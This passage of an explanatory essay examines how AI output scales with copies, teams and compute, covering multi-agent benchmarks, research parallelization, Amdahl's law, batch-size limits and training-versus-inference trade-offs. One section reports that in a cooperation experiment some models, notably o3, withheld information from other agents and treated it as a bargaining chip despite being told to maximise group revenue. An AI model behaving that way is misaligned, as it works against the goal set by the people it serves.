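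Kim, Gu and colleagues also varied team size from one to nine agents for two models. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, while debating teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer. Across all tasks, teams rarely helped when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45 percent of the time. This rule was right in 15 of 16 further cases. The later version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, calls it "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle".

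Combining agents' results takes extra work, and skipping that work is risky. Teams whose agents worked alone and had their answers joined without checking failed 63 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for single agents. The paper also reports that such teams amplify errors 17.2 times, but that figure estimates the extra work visible in the agents' records. Their failure rate was only about 1.2 times as high.

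### Failing to share information

Agents may also cooperate badly when communication is free. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, gave ten agents different parts of a set of 100 pieces of information. Each agent always had two tasks, each needing four pieces. The agents were told to maximise the group's revenue, and over 20 rounds they could request pieces, send them at no cost and submit finished tasks. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 20 agents.

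| Model | Tasks completed, 10 agents | Tasks completed, 20 agents | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 161 | 293 | 1.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | 204 | 1.5 |
| o3-mini | 103 | 187 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84 | 82 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 75 | 121 | 1.6 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 62 | 108 | 1.7 |
| o3 | 34 | 73 | 2.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 | 27 | 2.3 |
| Program that always cooperates | 204 | 400 | 2.0 |

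Each agent had its own tasks, so doubling the number of agents also doubled the available work. A program that followed the best policy completed almost twice as many tasks, but most of the models did not double their output. DeepSeek-R1's output did not increase, although its results varied widely between runs. The two models that more than doubled their output started from very low levels.

The paper describes a collapse in efficiency with 20 agents, from 99.8 to 73.2 percent for Gemini-2.5-Pro, but the two figures appear to measure different things. The first is the share of ready tasks that agents submitted, while the second equals completed tasks divided by a capacity of 400. Dividing the ten-agent result by its capacity of 200 gives 80.5 percent, so the decline on the second measure is much smaller, at 7.3 percentage points.

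Much of the shortfall came from agents withholding information. When a program answered all requests automatically, o3 completed 95 percent as many tasks as the ideal program. When a program made the requests and o3 decided whether to answer them, it completed 15 percent as many. In its written reasoning, o3 often treated information as something to bargain with. Giving agents a bonus of 10 percent of a task's value for each piece of information they shared nearly tripled o3's output, and telling agents the best policy doubled GPT-5-mini's. Such losses result from how the models behave and can be reduced without adding resources.

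Tasks that require close joint work remain difficult for teams of agents. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), language-model teams scored about 6 percent at every difficulty level, and larger models were not consistently better. The teams did better at handing work over, which allows some delay, than at building things together. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Cemri and colleagues analyzed seven multi-agent systems on more than 200 tasks and found that gains over single agents were often minimal. About 42 percent of failures came from poor specifications, such as unclear roles, and 37 percent came from misunderstandings or lost information between agents.

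### Copies that think alike

Even copies that cooperate perfectly may add little if they have the same ideas and make the same mistakes. Suppose each copy gives an estimate with an error of the same typical size, and any two errors have a correlation of r. Averaging n copies is then as accurate as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)·r)

independent workers. If r is 0.5, 16 copies are worth 1.9 independent workers, and no number of copies is worth more than 2.

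*Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, ICLR, 2026) develops a similar idea for agents that vote or debate. It counts *effective channels*, the distinct lines of reasoning in a team's output. In its model, each channel removes on average at least a fraction α of the remaining uncertainty, so at most (1 − α)^K of the original uncertainty remains after K channels. Adding identical agents soon stops increasing K, but adding agents with different models, instructions or tools can keep increasing it.

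The experiments used Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Two varied agents could match or beat 16 identical ones. Giving eight agents different personas also raised their accuracy on school mathematics problems, from 90.5 to 93.7 percent when they voted and from 75.4 to 85.7 percent when they debated. Variety delays diminishing returns but does not eliminate them, because in the formula each new channel still removes less uncertainty than the one before.

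Adding variety can also lower a team's ability. Kim, Gu and colleagues tested 13 mixed teams on web browsing. Mixed teams with a coordinator scored on average 12.6 percentage points lower than teams using only the stronger model, and mixed debating teams scored only 2 points higher. An operator with one model far better than the rest would probably have to get variety by changing that model's instructions, tools or training instead of adding weaker models.

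### Larger teams with better organisation

Two systems from late 2026 kept improving at much larger team sizes, which suggests that the earlier peaks came partly from poor organisation. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaced direct messages with a searchable store of findings. Each search returns a limited number of entries, ranked by relevance and by how often later entries cite them. How much an agent reads therefore depends on how often it searches, not on team size.

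Increasing the number of agents running the model Qwen3.5-9B from 1 to 16 raised success from 38.1 to 65.3 percent on web research and from 24.0 to 56.0 percent on mathematical proofs. On software repair, Qwen3.5-9B teams stopped improving after eight agents. In a test that required finding contradictions in software manuals, eight agents running Claude-5-Sonnet found 57.5 percent of them, compared with 10.6 percent for one agent. That is close to a proportional gain, but Qi and colleagues designed the test to reward teams that combine information, and they did not penalize false reports.

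In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) tested teams of up to 1,024 agents, all running GPT-5.6-sol. The agents had six hours to recreate large programs from scratch, without internet access. Without a central coordinator, they chose their own subtasks, announced them to avoid overlaps, checked their work and merged it into a shared code base. In the larger teams, some agents came to specialize in reviewing or merging other agents' code.

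On the five hardest programs in the benchmark, one agent passed an average of 19.3 percent of tests, 8 agents passed 20.7 percent, 32 passed 26.5 percent and 128 passed 28.8 percent. On pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats, the share rose from 33.9 percent with one agent to 50.9 percent with 128 and 55.1 percent with 1,024. A single agent scores well below the 45 percent threshold on these tasks, so the gains are consistent with the rule from Kim, Gu and colleagues.

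Total compute grew with the team, unlike in their experiment. Returns still diminished steeply, with 128 times as many agents passing about 1.5 times as many tests. The share of tests passed may understate the gain, because the remaining tests could be harder. Speed is easier to interpret. On pandoc, 128 agents had passed 30 percent of the tests by the half-hour check, while 32 agents needed an hour and 8 agents needed an hour and a half. Sixteen times as many agents reached that point in roughly a third of the time.

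### The parallelization penalty in research

Research is also a shared task, and economists use one exponent to describe how much efficiency it loses when done in parallel. In Charles Jones's 1995 growth model, the rate of discovery is proportional to S^λ, where S is research effort and λ is the parallelization penalty that Whitfill and Wu also use. Doubling the effort doubles the rate of discovery only if λ is 1. Economists usually assume it is lower because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, an effect they call "stepping on toes".

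In a small example from *AgentRxiv* (2025), three automated laboratories of AI researchers that shared their papers improved faster than one laboratory, but cost about three times as much ($280 against $92). The three sometimes ran similar experiments because they could not see each other's unfinished work.

The table shows what different values of λ would mean for a large number of copies.

| λ | Speed of research with 100 times the effort | Effort needed for 100 times the speed |
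|---|---|---|
| 1 | × 100 | × 100 |
| 0.75 | × 32 | × 464 |
| 0.5 | × 10 | × 10,000 |
| 0.4 | × 6.3 | × 100,000 |

With λ = 0.5, 100 times the copies make research 10 times as fast, so the average copy contributes a tenth as much as before. In Whitfill and Wu's equation, λ applies to labour and experiment compute taken together, so research would still be only 10 times as fast if compute also grew 100-fold. The rate of discovery has decreasing returns to scale even when both inputs grow, because all the copies are working on the same research problem.

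Estimates of λ are scarce and uncertain. *GATE* cites a value of about 0.4 for human work on Stockfish, a chess program with unusually good records of its development. It uses 0.14 for the effect of research spending, because labour does not grow in proportion to spending. The lower figure combines the parallelization penalty with the difficulty of hiring, so it does not apply when the number of copies is already known. The Agensh timings for pandoc imply an exponent of about 0.4, but they come from half-hourly checks on one programming task.

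For the wider economy, Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, undertook a meta-analysis because published results varied so much that the size of the effect was hard to judge. Part of the difficulty is that λ is easily confused with the tendency of discoveries to become harder to make. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses the equation

growth rate of technology = α·S^λ·A^(−β)

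where A is the level of technology and β measures how quickly further progress becomes harder. If technology grows at a steady rate, λ times the growth rate of research effort must equal β times the growth rate of technology. A steady trend therefore reveals only the ratio of λ to β. An often-cited estimate by Bloom and colleagues, β = 3.1, assumes that λ is 1, but λ = 0.5 with β = 1.55 would fit such a trend equally well.

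Estimates of λ from human research may not carry over to AI. When a field expands quickly, new researchers may be less able than existing ones, while a new copy of a model is as able as the first. That would make λ higher for AI. But copies are more likely than people to have the same ideas, which would make it lower. Varying the copies and organising them better could raise λ, though no study has yet measured by how much in AI research.

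An operator can also avoid much of the penalty by working on several problems at once. Suppose it divides 100 copies equally among m unrelated problems, and λ is 0.5 within each. Total progress is m·√(100/m), or 10·√m, times one copy's progress on one problem. One team of 100 therefore makes 10 times as much progress as a single copy, four teams of 25 make 20 times as much in total, and 100 copies on separate problems make 100 times as much. In the last case, however, each problem advances only at the speed of a single copy. The extra progress from splitting the copies is also worth less if the additional problems matter less than the first.

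## Steps that take time whatever is spent

Most projects include steps that have to happen in order. Builders cannot put up walls until the foundation has set, and a program cannot use a result before computing it. *Serial time* is the time taken by steps that must wait for earlier ones. Extra workers, chips or copies of an AI can share the rest of a project, but they cannot start a step before its inputs exist.

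### Amdahl's law and Gustafson's reply

The computer architect Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that even a little serial work severely limits what parallel computers can achieve. If a fraction s of a job is serial and n processors divide the rest equally, they finish the job faster than one processor by a factor of

speed-up = 1/(s + (1 − s)/n)

If 5 percent of a job is serial work, which processors can't divide among themselves, 10 processors are 6.9 times as fast as one, 100 are 16.8 times as fast and 1,000 are 19.6 times as fast. Adding processors can never make the job more than 20 times as fast, because if it takes one processor 20 hours, the serial work still takes an hour.

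The same arithmetic applies when greater intelligence speeds up only part of a project. Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus on 11 January 2020. Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled the design of their vaccine two days later, and the US regulator authorised it on 18 December. If an AI had designed the vaccine instantly and nothing else had changed, the process would have taken 340 days instead of 342.

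Under Amdahl's law, a computer with 1,024 processors can achieve a speed-up of only 91 if 1 percent of the work is serial, and 24 if 4 percent is. Yet Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, reported a speed-up of 1,016 for a simulation of fluid flow. Amdahl's law assumes that the job stays the same as processors are added, but Gustafson argued that in practice people run larger jobs on more powerful computers. The serial part may then hardly grow, while the part that processors can share grows with the machine. If s′ is the serial share of the running time on a parallel computer with n processors, the speed-up for the larger job is s′ + (1 − s′)·n. With s′ at 5 percent and 1,024 processors, the speed-up is 973.

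*Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* shows that the two laws are mathematically equivalent. Five percent of the running time on 1,024 processors is about 0.005 percent of the time the same job would take on one processor, and using that figure in Amdahl's formula also gives a speedup of 973. Extra processors have steeply diminishing returns when the aim is to finish a given job sooner, but nearly constant returns when the aim is to do a larger job in the same time.

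Fan, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Tensor Parallelism*, measured how computing speed changed with the number of chips while training a model with 2 trillion parameters at the chipmaker NVIDIA. When they tripled both the number of chips, from 4,096 to 12,288, and the text processed at each step, total computing speed rose 2.95-fold. When they doubled the chips from 6,144 to 12,288 and kept the text per step the same, speed rose 1.83-fold. These figures measure calculations per second. How much the model learns from the extra calculations depends on how much text each step can usefully process.

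### Serial steps in training

At each training step, the chips process a *batch* of text, calculate how to adjust the model's parameters to reduce its errors, and make the adjustment. The next step starts from the adjusted parameters, so it can't begin until the current step finishes. Larger batches let more chips work at once and reduce the number of steps needed to process the same text.

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, explained why this eventually stops helping. A small batch gives a noisy estimate of the best adjustment, and averaging over more text reduces the noise. Once the estimate is accurate, doubling the batch doubles the computation but hardly improves the step. They found that the number of steps S and the number of training examples E needed to reach a given level of performance roughly satisfy

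(S/S_min − 1)·(E/E_min − 1) = 1

S_min is the fewest steps that could reach that level with unlimited examples, and E_min is the fewest examples that could reach it with unlimited steps. The *critical batch size* is E_min/S_min.

| Batch size, relative to the critical size | Steps, relative to the minimum | Examples, relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 11 |
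| 100 | 1.01 | 101 |

The number of steps largely determines the training time, and the number of examples determines the compute. Increasing the batch size from the critical size to ten times that size cuts the number of steps by 45 percent but multiplies the compute by 5.5. Another tenfold increase cuts the remaining steps by only 8 percent and multiplies the compute by a further 9.

The critical batch size can change during a training run. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (Merrill, Arora and colleagues, 2025) found that it was close to zero at the start, rose quickly and then levelled off at about 17 million tokens. It was similar for models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. By starting with small batches and doubling the batch size twice, the researchers trained the smaller model in 43 percent fewer steps than the original run and reached a slightly lower loss, which means that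 much of the original run's serial time was avoidable.

Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, added the number of steps to the scaling law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/M^β + C/K^γ

Here E is again the loss of an ideal predictor, N is the number of parameters, M is the batch size in tokens and K is the number of steps. If K is fixed, larger models and batches cannot lower the loss below E + C/K^γ, much as a fixed amount of text sets a floor. In one of the fits, the best batch size grew roughly as the 0.57th power of the amount of text, so ten times as much text would need about 2.7 times as many steps. That fit also put E near zero, which is implausible for real language, so the exponents are uncertain.

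*The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) shows that training with too few steps can raise the loss, even when the amount of text stays the same. With one training method, cutting the number of steps from 13,000 to 3,250 raised the loss from 3.254 to 3.276. The loss rose to 3.297 with 1,625 steps and 3.383 with 813. A different method did better with 813 steps, but its loss was still 3.362.

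### Delays between chips

Each training step also contains serial work. Each layer of a language model processes the output of the one before, so a step has to pass through every layer and back again. Chips that share the work must also exchange results. Adding network connections lets them send more data at once but doesn't shorten the delay before a message arrives, known as *latency*.

*Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) estimated how large a three-month training run could be with the chips and methods of the time. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected chips to start spending much of their time waiting for data in runs above about 10^28 FLOP, roughly 100 times the largest run then completed. At the speed that Fan and colleagues reached in 2026, a three-month run of 10^28 FLOP would need more than a million chips. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph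 thought that latency alone would prevent runs above about 10^31 FLOP from finishing in three months.

By their figures, a multiplication on a chip took at least about 4.5 microseconds, and combining results among eight chips in one machine took about 10. For a run of 10^31 FLOP, their rule of thumb gives a model with around 700 layers, which would have to do about 2,800 multiplications in sequence at every step. Each step would then last at least 0.04 seconds, so three months would allow fewer than 200 million steps, however many chips were used.

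The estimate assumed that useful batches would grow only as the sixth root of training compute, so a millionfold increase in compute would allow batches just ten times larger. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph noted that much larger batches would make much larger runs possible, and better training methods have since made larger batches more practical. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) compared AdamW, the usual method for adjusting parameters, with two newer methods, Muon and SOAP. The newer methods remained stable and effective with batches of up to 100 million tokens, while AdamW got worse. Fan and colleagues also used Muon, with batches of about 100 million tokens in their largest run, so their nearly proportional gain in computing speed depended on batches of that size being useful. But the runs comparing the three methods used about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, far below the sizes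 at which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected trouble.

Latency matters at smaller scales too. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes how the fixed delays of many small messages added up when engineers trained the Swiss model Apertus. After much tuning, they kept about 80 percent efficiency on 4,096 chips. *Agora* (2026) reports that when a model was trained on computers connected over the internet, latency limited its speed, rather than the amount of data the connections could carry. Latency should slow larger models less, because each chip does more calculation between messages.

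Running a model is also partly serial, since it normally generates each token from the ones before. *Understanding and Improving Communication Performance in Multi-node LLM Inference* (2025) found that adding chips beyond 16 left response times unchanged or made them longer. In reinforcement learning, a few very long attempts can leave most of the chips idle until they finish. *RL in the Wild* (2025) reports that the training stage for one mathematics task took 301 seconds on 32 chips and 449 seconds on 128, with communication accounting for the extra time. Better software could remove some of that delay, but a model still has to finish generating a long answer before it can be trained on the result.

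### Waiting for cells, patients, chips and concrete

Bacteria such as *E. coli* can divide every 20 minutes in good conditions, while many human cells grown in a laboratory divide about once a day. Growing a billion cells from one takes about 30 rounds of division, or 10 hours for the bacteria and a month for the human cells. More equipment will not make a cell divide faster than its biology allows. But starting with 1,000 human cells instead of one saves ten rounds, or about ten days.

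Clinical trials involve several kinds of waiting. Moderna's main COVID-19 vaccine trial gave about 30,000 volunteers two injections 28 days apart, and the US regulator wanted a median of two months' follow-up after the second. The gap between injections and the follow-up together took about three months. The trial also had to wait for enough volunteers to catch the virus, but recruiting more people shortens that wait because more of them will be infected each week.

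Vaccines had typically taken around ten years to develop. In 2020, governments paid for manufacturing before the trial results were in, and companies overlapped stages they would normally have run one after another. This removed years of delay, but the immune system still took as long to respond. A trial that measures five-year survival is harder to shorten, unless doctors can find an earlier sign that reliably predicts survival.

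An advanced computer chip typically spends three months or more in the factory and goes through over a thousand steps. Manufacturers build it up in layers, so they can't do all the steps at once. But the silicon wafers spend much of that time queueing for expensive machines that factories try to keep busy. Urgent wafers can jump the queue, which delays others. A factory with more spare machines could shorten the wait for everyone, at a higher cost per chip.

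In construction, engineers often specify the strength concrete must reach after 28 days, though faster-setting mixes are available. Planning and permits can add much longer delays. The engineering company Exyte estimates that building a chip factory takes about 19 months in Taiwan and 38 in the United States. Concrete has to set in both places, so around half of the American total is probably avoidable. In 2024 the AI company xAI said it had built a data centre with 100,000 chips in 122 days, using an existing factory building. Starting with a building saved construction time, just as starting with more cells saves rounds of division.

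### The rising cost of haste

In the 1960s the economist F. M. Scherer described how the cost of a development project rises as its managers shorten the schedule. They may start one stage before they have the results of an earlier one, and then have to redo work. They may pay for several approaches at once because there is no time to try them in turn. Adding staff to the same task also has diminishing returns.

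Suppose each approach takes a year, costs £1 million and has an independent one-in-two chance of working. Trying them in turn until one succeeds takes two years and costs £2 million on average. Trying five at once costs £5 million and gives a 97 percent chance of success within a year. Trying ten at once costs £10 million and raises the chance to 99.9 percent, but the result still takes a year, however much is spent.

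The management scholars Ingemar Dierickx and Karel Cool called such losses *time compression diseconomies* in 1989. In one of their examples, business students may learn less in a one-year course than in a two-year course, even if every input other than time is doubled. They attributed this to diminishing returns, with time as the fixed input.

Removing unnecessary waiting from a slow project can make it both quicker and cheaper, because rent, interest and staff cost money for as long as the project runs. Scherer's rising cost applies once managers have removed that waiting and start paying for duplicated work or equipment that stands idle.

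### Amodei's limits and ways around them

The essay by Amodei that Marginal Revolution quoted is called *Machines of Loving Grace*. *Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an online simulator based on it, lists five limits on how much intelligence can speed up progress:

- Experiments take real time.
- Some problems need data that nobody can generate instantly.
- Some systems are too complex to predict well.
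- People may resist changes, or the process may require their involvement.
- Physical laws set absolute limits.

The first of these is the plainest example of serial time. The others can also cause waiting, but some of it is easier to avoid. For instance, a regulator can change a rule that slows trials, but nobody can change the speed of light.

Amodei expected many of these limits to loosen as AI found ways around them, for example by developing laboratory tests to replace slower animal experiments. He predicted that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. Under Amdahl's law, this tenfold speed-up is the maximum possible if 10 percent of the original time can't be shortened.

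Critics think Amodei may have underestimated how much a very capable AI could shorten these delays, partly because better-chosen experiments can reduce the number of rounds. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 samples is contaminated and each test takes a day. Testing one sample a day could take 999 days. Mixing half of the remaining samples together and testing the mixture halves the number of suspects each day, which finds the contaminated sample in 10 days. A faster plan numbers the samples in binary and prepares ten mixtures, one for each digit, containing the samples that have a 1 in that place. The mixtures that test positive show which digits of the contaminated sample's number are 1, so testing all ten at once identifies it in one day. Planning and parallel testing can't reduce the wait below that day, because the test itself takes that long.

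Simulation can replace physical experiments entirely when researchers know enough about the system. Some critics argue that since the basic laws of physics are largely known, experiments mainly save researchers from doing calculations. Others reply that the laws do not specify the starting conditions, such as which molecules are in a particular cell. A simulation still needs those facts, and a chaotic system may be impossible to predict for long even with very good measurements. Nobody knows how few experiments a much more capable AI would need, because the number human researchers need is a poor guide to the minimum.

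An AI that thinks 100 times as fast as a person could do eight years' worth of thinking during a 30-day experiment. That would help it choose the next experiment well, but further thought would probably help less as the AI ran out of things to learn from the existing results. Waiting would also make up a much larger share of every project than it would for a person.

### Scientists' growing backlogs

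A survey from September 2026 suggests that physical testing is already becoming a bottleneck. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), by Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists reported that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 percent said it had shrunk.

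Hall adds in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44 percent said their main bottleneck had moved over the previous two years to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection. Of the scientists who saved time with AI, 46 percent spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. A computer can check a mathematical proof against formal rules, but scientists have to test a predicted protein function in a living system.

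The survey recruited scientists through online panels, so it may include too many frequent users of AI, and its figures are the scientists' own estimates. A growing backlog means that scientists are producing hypotheses faster than they can test them, but it doesn't prove that the tests themselves are impossible to speed up. More laboratories, staff or robots could partly remedy the backlog. Hall quotes James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford University, who says that automated laboratories can be very expensive and that animal work is much harder to automate than some chemistry.

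In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied 1,819 academic scientists who used ChatGPT. Of those who answered a survey, 98 percent expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. Yet reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages to ChatGPT. Faster reading and writing can shorten a project only by the time those tasks used to take, unless they also lead to better experiments.

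### Waiting, deadlines and rivals

Long waits limit how soon a result arrives, but not necessarily how many results arrive each year. A company that starts a one-year trial every week will finish one every week after the first year. With twice as many laboratories, patients and staff, it could finish two a week. Its returns to scale can therefore be constant even though no single trial gets shorter. This requires the trials to be independent, because a company that needs one result to design the next trial still has to wait a year.

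An agent without a deadline can get more time by waiting. If each round of experiments takes 30 days and depends on the results of the last, the agent can complete 12 rounds in a year and about 120 in ten years. An agent with a 90-day deadline can complete only three. With 1,000 times as many laboratories, it could test more possibilities in each round, but it could not complete a fourth.

Rivals create a similar pressure even without a fixed deadline. In the batch-size example, a patient developer could use a tenth of the critical batch size, while a hurried one used ten times it. The hurried developer would finish in a tenth of the steps but use ten times the compute. If most of the reward goes to whoever finishes first, each developer may find using the extra compute worthwhile, although both would use less if they could agree to slow down.

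## Why returns to scale can increase

Copying an operation can double its output, though shared tasks or serial steps can hold the gain below that. Output can also more than double, because the larger operation may improve the designs that all its copies use, spread a fixed cost over more output, or get better through practice.

### Better designs for every copy

In the replication argument, λ copies of an operation produce λ times the output with the same design. Romer adds one step. If nonrival inputs such as designs are productive, and they increase too, output must be higher than it was with the old ones:

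F(λR, λN) > F(λR, N) = λF(R, N)

If returns to the rival inputs are constant, returns to rival and nonrival inputs together are increasing. Romer's example is the personal computer industry, with output measured as the total instructions per second that the new machines can carry out. Doubling the silicon, steel, workers and equipment doubles the number of computers. A new chip design from Intel might also double the speed of each computer. Together, the two changes quadruple output.

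The second change takes research, and doubling the research rarely makes a design twice as good. In "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020), Bloom and colleagues measured how much more research improvements have come to require. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Across the US economy, the growth from a given amount of research halved about every 13 years.

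In the equation for technology growth given earlier, α·S^λ·A^(−β), β represents this rising difficulty. (Here λ is the parallelization penalty, not the number of copies.) If an economy keeps its research effort S twice as high as it would otherwise be for long enough, its technology ends up 2^(λ/β) times as advanced. For the whole economy, Bloom and colleagues estimate β = 3.1 with λ = 1, which gives a factor of 1.25. For chip density, their β is about 0.2, which gives a factor of 32. Only the ratio of λ to β matters here, so we don't need to estimate the two separately, which is difficult.

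The economy-wide estimate implies that doubling researchers and all rival inputs would eventually multiply output by 2.5. Returns to scale are smaller when ideas get harder to find, but they are still increasing. However, a single doubling of research then cannot permanently raise the growth rate, and steady growth requires an ever larger research effort.

### Spreading a fixed cost

A developer pays to create a model before anyone uses it, and that cost is the same whether the model has a thousand customers or a billion. The average cost per use is this fixed cost divided by the number of uses, plus the cost of running the model once.

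Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and development and $2.7 billion on inference. The estimates are somewhat speculative because they rest on press reports. The table shows how the average cost would have changed with more use if spending on research and development compute had stayed the same and spending on inference had grown in proportion to use.

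| Use | Research and development compute | Inference compute | Compute cost per use, relative to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 level | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 100% |
| × 2 | $4.1 billion | $5.4 billion | 70% |
| × 10 | $4.1 billion | $27 billion | 46% |
| × 100 | $4.1 billion | $270 billion | 40% |

Most of the saving comes early, and the average cost cannot fall below the cost of inference. Returns to scale are also largest early. Doubling the compute budget while keeping the same models would leave $9.5 billion for inference, enough for 3.5 times the output. The next doubling would multiply output by 2.4, and later doublings by factors closer and closer to 2.

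A company with few customers has more to gain from growth. The Chinese company Z.ai spent $183 million on compute for research and development in the first half of 2025 and $9 million on inference. Doubling usage would have cut its compute cost per use by 48 percent.

In practice, research costs do not stay fixed for long. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, up from $433 million in all of 2023.

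### Train once, deploy many

Spending more on training can produce a better model, which raises the output of every copy. Epoch AI calls this the "train-once-deploy-many" property and derives the returns to scale from two assumptions. Let f(T, I) be the output from training compute T and inference compute I.

The first assumption is that a given model's output is proportional to inference compute, because twice as many copies do twice as much work. Then f(T, I) = g(T)·I for some function g. This assumption fits copies that serve separate customers better than copies that work together on one task.

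The second assumption is that training can replace inference at a constant rate. A developer who multiplies training compute by x can divide inference compute by x^c and still get the same output, where c is a positive constant. Written in the other direction, this is

f(T, I) = f(T/x, I·x^c)

Setting x equal to T turns the right-hand side into f(1, I·T^c). By the first assumption this equals g(1)·I·T^c, and g(1) is just a number. Output is therefore proportional to

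I · T^c

Doubling both training and inference compute multiplies output by 2^(1+c), or 4 if c is 1. For example, if a task takes 10 units of inference compute with the current model and c is 1, a model with twice the training compute needs only 5 units, so twice the inference compute completes four times as many tasks. Returns to scale are increasing for any c above zero. If c is 0.5, training compute alone has diminishing returns, but doubling both kinds of compute still multiplies output by about 2.8.

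Human economies also get increasing returns from better designs, but they cannot copy a trained worker, so Epoch AI finds the case for increasing returns stronger for AI.

The formula also implies that the balanced bundle of training and inference compute puts a share c/(1 + c) into training, which is half when c = 1. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* gives the example of a company that uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference. It could deliver the same performance with 10 units for each, a total of 20 units instead of 101.

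### How well training replaces inference

Epoch AI puts c at around 1, "though with substantial uncertainty". Much of the evidence comes from a 2023 review by Villalobos and Atkinson, which collected estimates of how far several methods could shift compute between training and inference. Dividing the training and inference ranges, both in powers of ten, gives a rough average c for each method.

| Method | Largest change in training compute | Largest change in inference compute | Implied c |
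|---|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model on more text | × 16 | × 5 | 0.6 |
| Searching through possible moves in games | × 40 | × 40 | 1 |
| Removing less useful parameters | × 10 | × 10 | 1 |
| Repeated attempts, expensive to check | × 10 | × 28 | 1.45 |
| Repeated attempts, cheap to check | × 1,000 | × 1,000,000 | 2 |

Most of these ranges are short. For the first method, the scaling law for language models shows why. The balanced model from the earlier table has 240 billion parameters and 4.2 trillion training tokens. Under the corrected constants, a model half that size could match its loss with 26 percent more training compute. A model a fifth of the size would need about 15 times the training compute and roughly 300 trillion tokens, the entire estimated stock of public human-written text. A model less than about a seventh of the size could not match it with any amount of training,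 because its size alone would keep its loss higher.

The cleanest measurement comes from *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), for which Andy Jones trained about 200 models to play Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. At each move, the models could search through more or fewer possible continuations. On a nine-by-nine board, a tenfold increase in training compute replaced about a 15-fold increase in inference compute, which makes c about 1.2. The exchange stopped once the search had shrunk to a single position, because inference could not be cut further. Jones had expected that improving play through inference would take much less compute than improving it through training, and suggested that the result arose because search has to improve only the current move while training has to improve play in every position.

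Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* gives a range equivalent to a c of 1 to 2, but it draws on work by Andy Jones and by Villalobos and Atkinson, so it adds little independent support.

Data on recent language models are messier. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compares models on GPQA-diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Models trained with about 10^25 FLOP reached 70 percent with about 111,300 tokens of inference, while those trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million. The paper describes this gap as 1.4 powers of ten, but the token counts differ by a factor of about 14, or 1.2 powers of ten, which implies a c of 1.2.

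Even that figure is based on tokens, and a larger model uses more compute per token. If the better-trained models had about 3.2 times as many parameters, in line with the square-root rule for balanced training, the smaller models used only 4.5 times as much inference compute as the larger ones, and c would be about 0.7. Newer models in the same data also scored higher at any given number of tokens, so better methods may explain part of the gap.

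The rate of exchange also depends on the task. Ruiloba Portilla compared two OpenAI models, one trained with nine times as much compute as the other. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, each extra token raised the larger model's score about five times as much as the smaller one's. On tau2-bench, which tests agents that use tools to help customers, the smaller model gained more per token.

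A formula with a constant c also has no limit on how much inference can make up for poor training. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, used one that does. They fitted it to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters, each of which could make k attempts at a question:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

L measures how often all k attempts fail, and G and γ are constants. More attempts shrink only the last term, so L stays high for a badly trained model however many attempts it makes. For a fixed inference budget, a smaller model can make more attempts, and the best models were much smaller, and trained on much more text per parameter, than they would be under the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter. Roberts and colleagues counted a question as solved if any attempt was correct, a measure that is useful only where someone can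 recognise the correct answer.

### Where the effect ends

Returns can increase over a long expansion even if training and inference compute can replace each other only within a narrow range of ratios. Suppose c is 1 and training can replace inference only while neither is more than ten times the other. A company starts with 1 unit of training compute and 10 of inference. It can switch to 10 units of training and 1 of inference with no change in output. It can then run 100 times as many copies, which takes 100 units of inference compute and multiplies output by 100. The company now uses ten times as much of each kind of compute as it did at the start, and the ratio stayed within the range throughout. It can repeat the process as long as the same exchange is available at the larger size.

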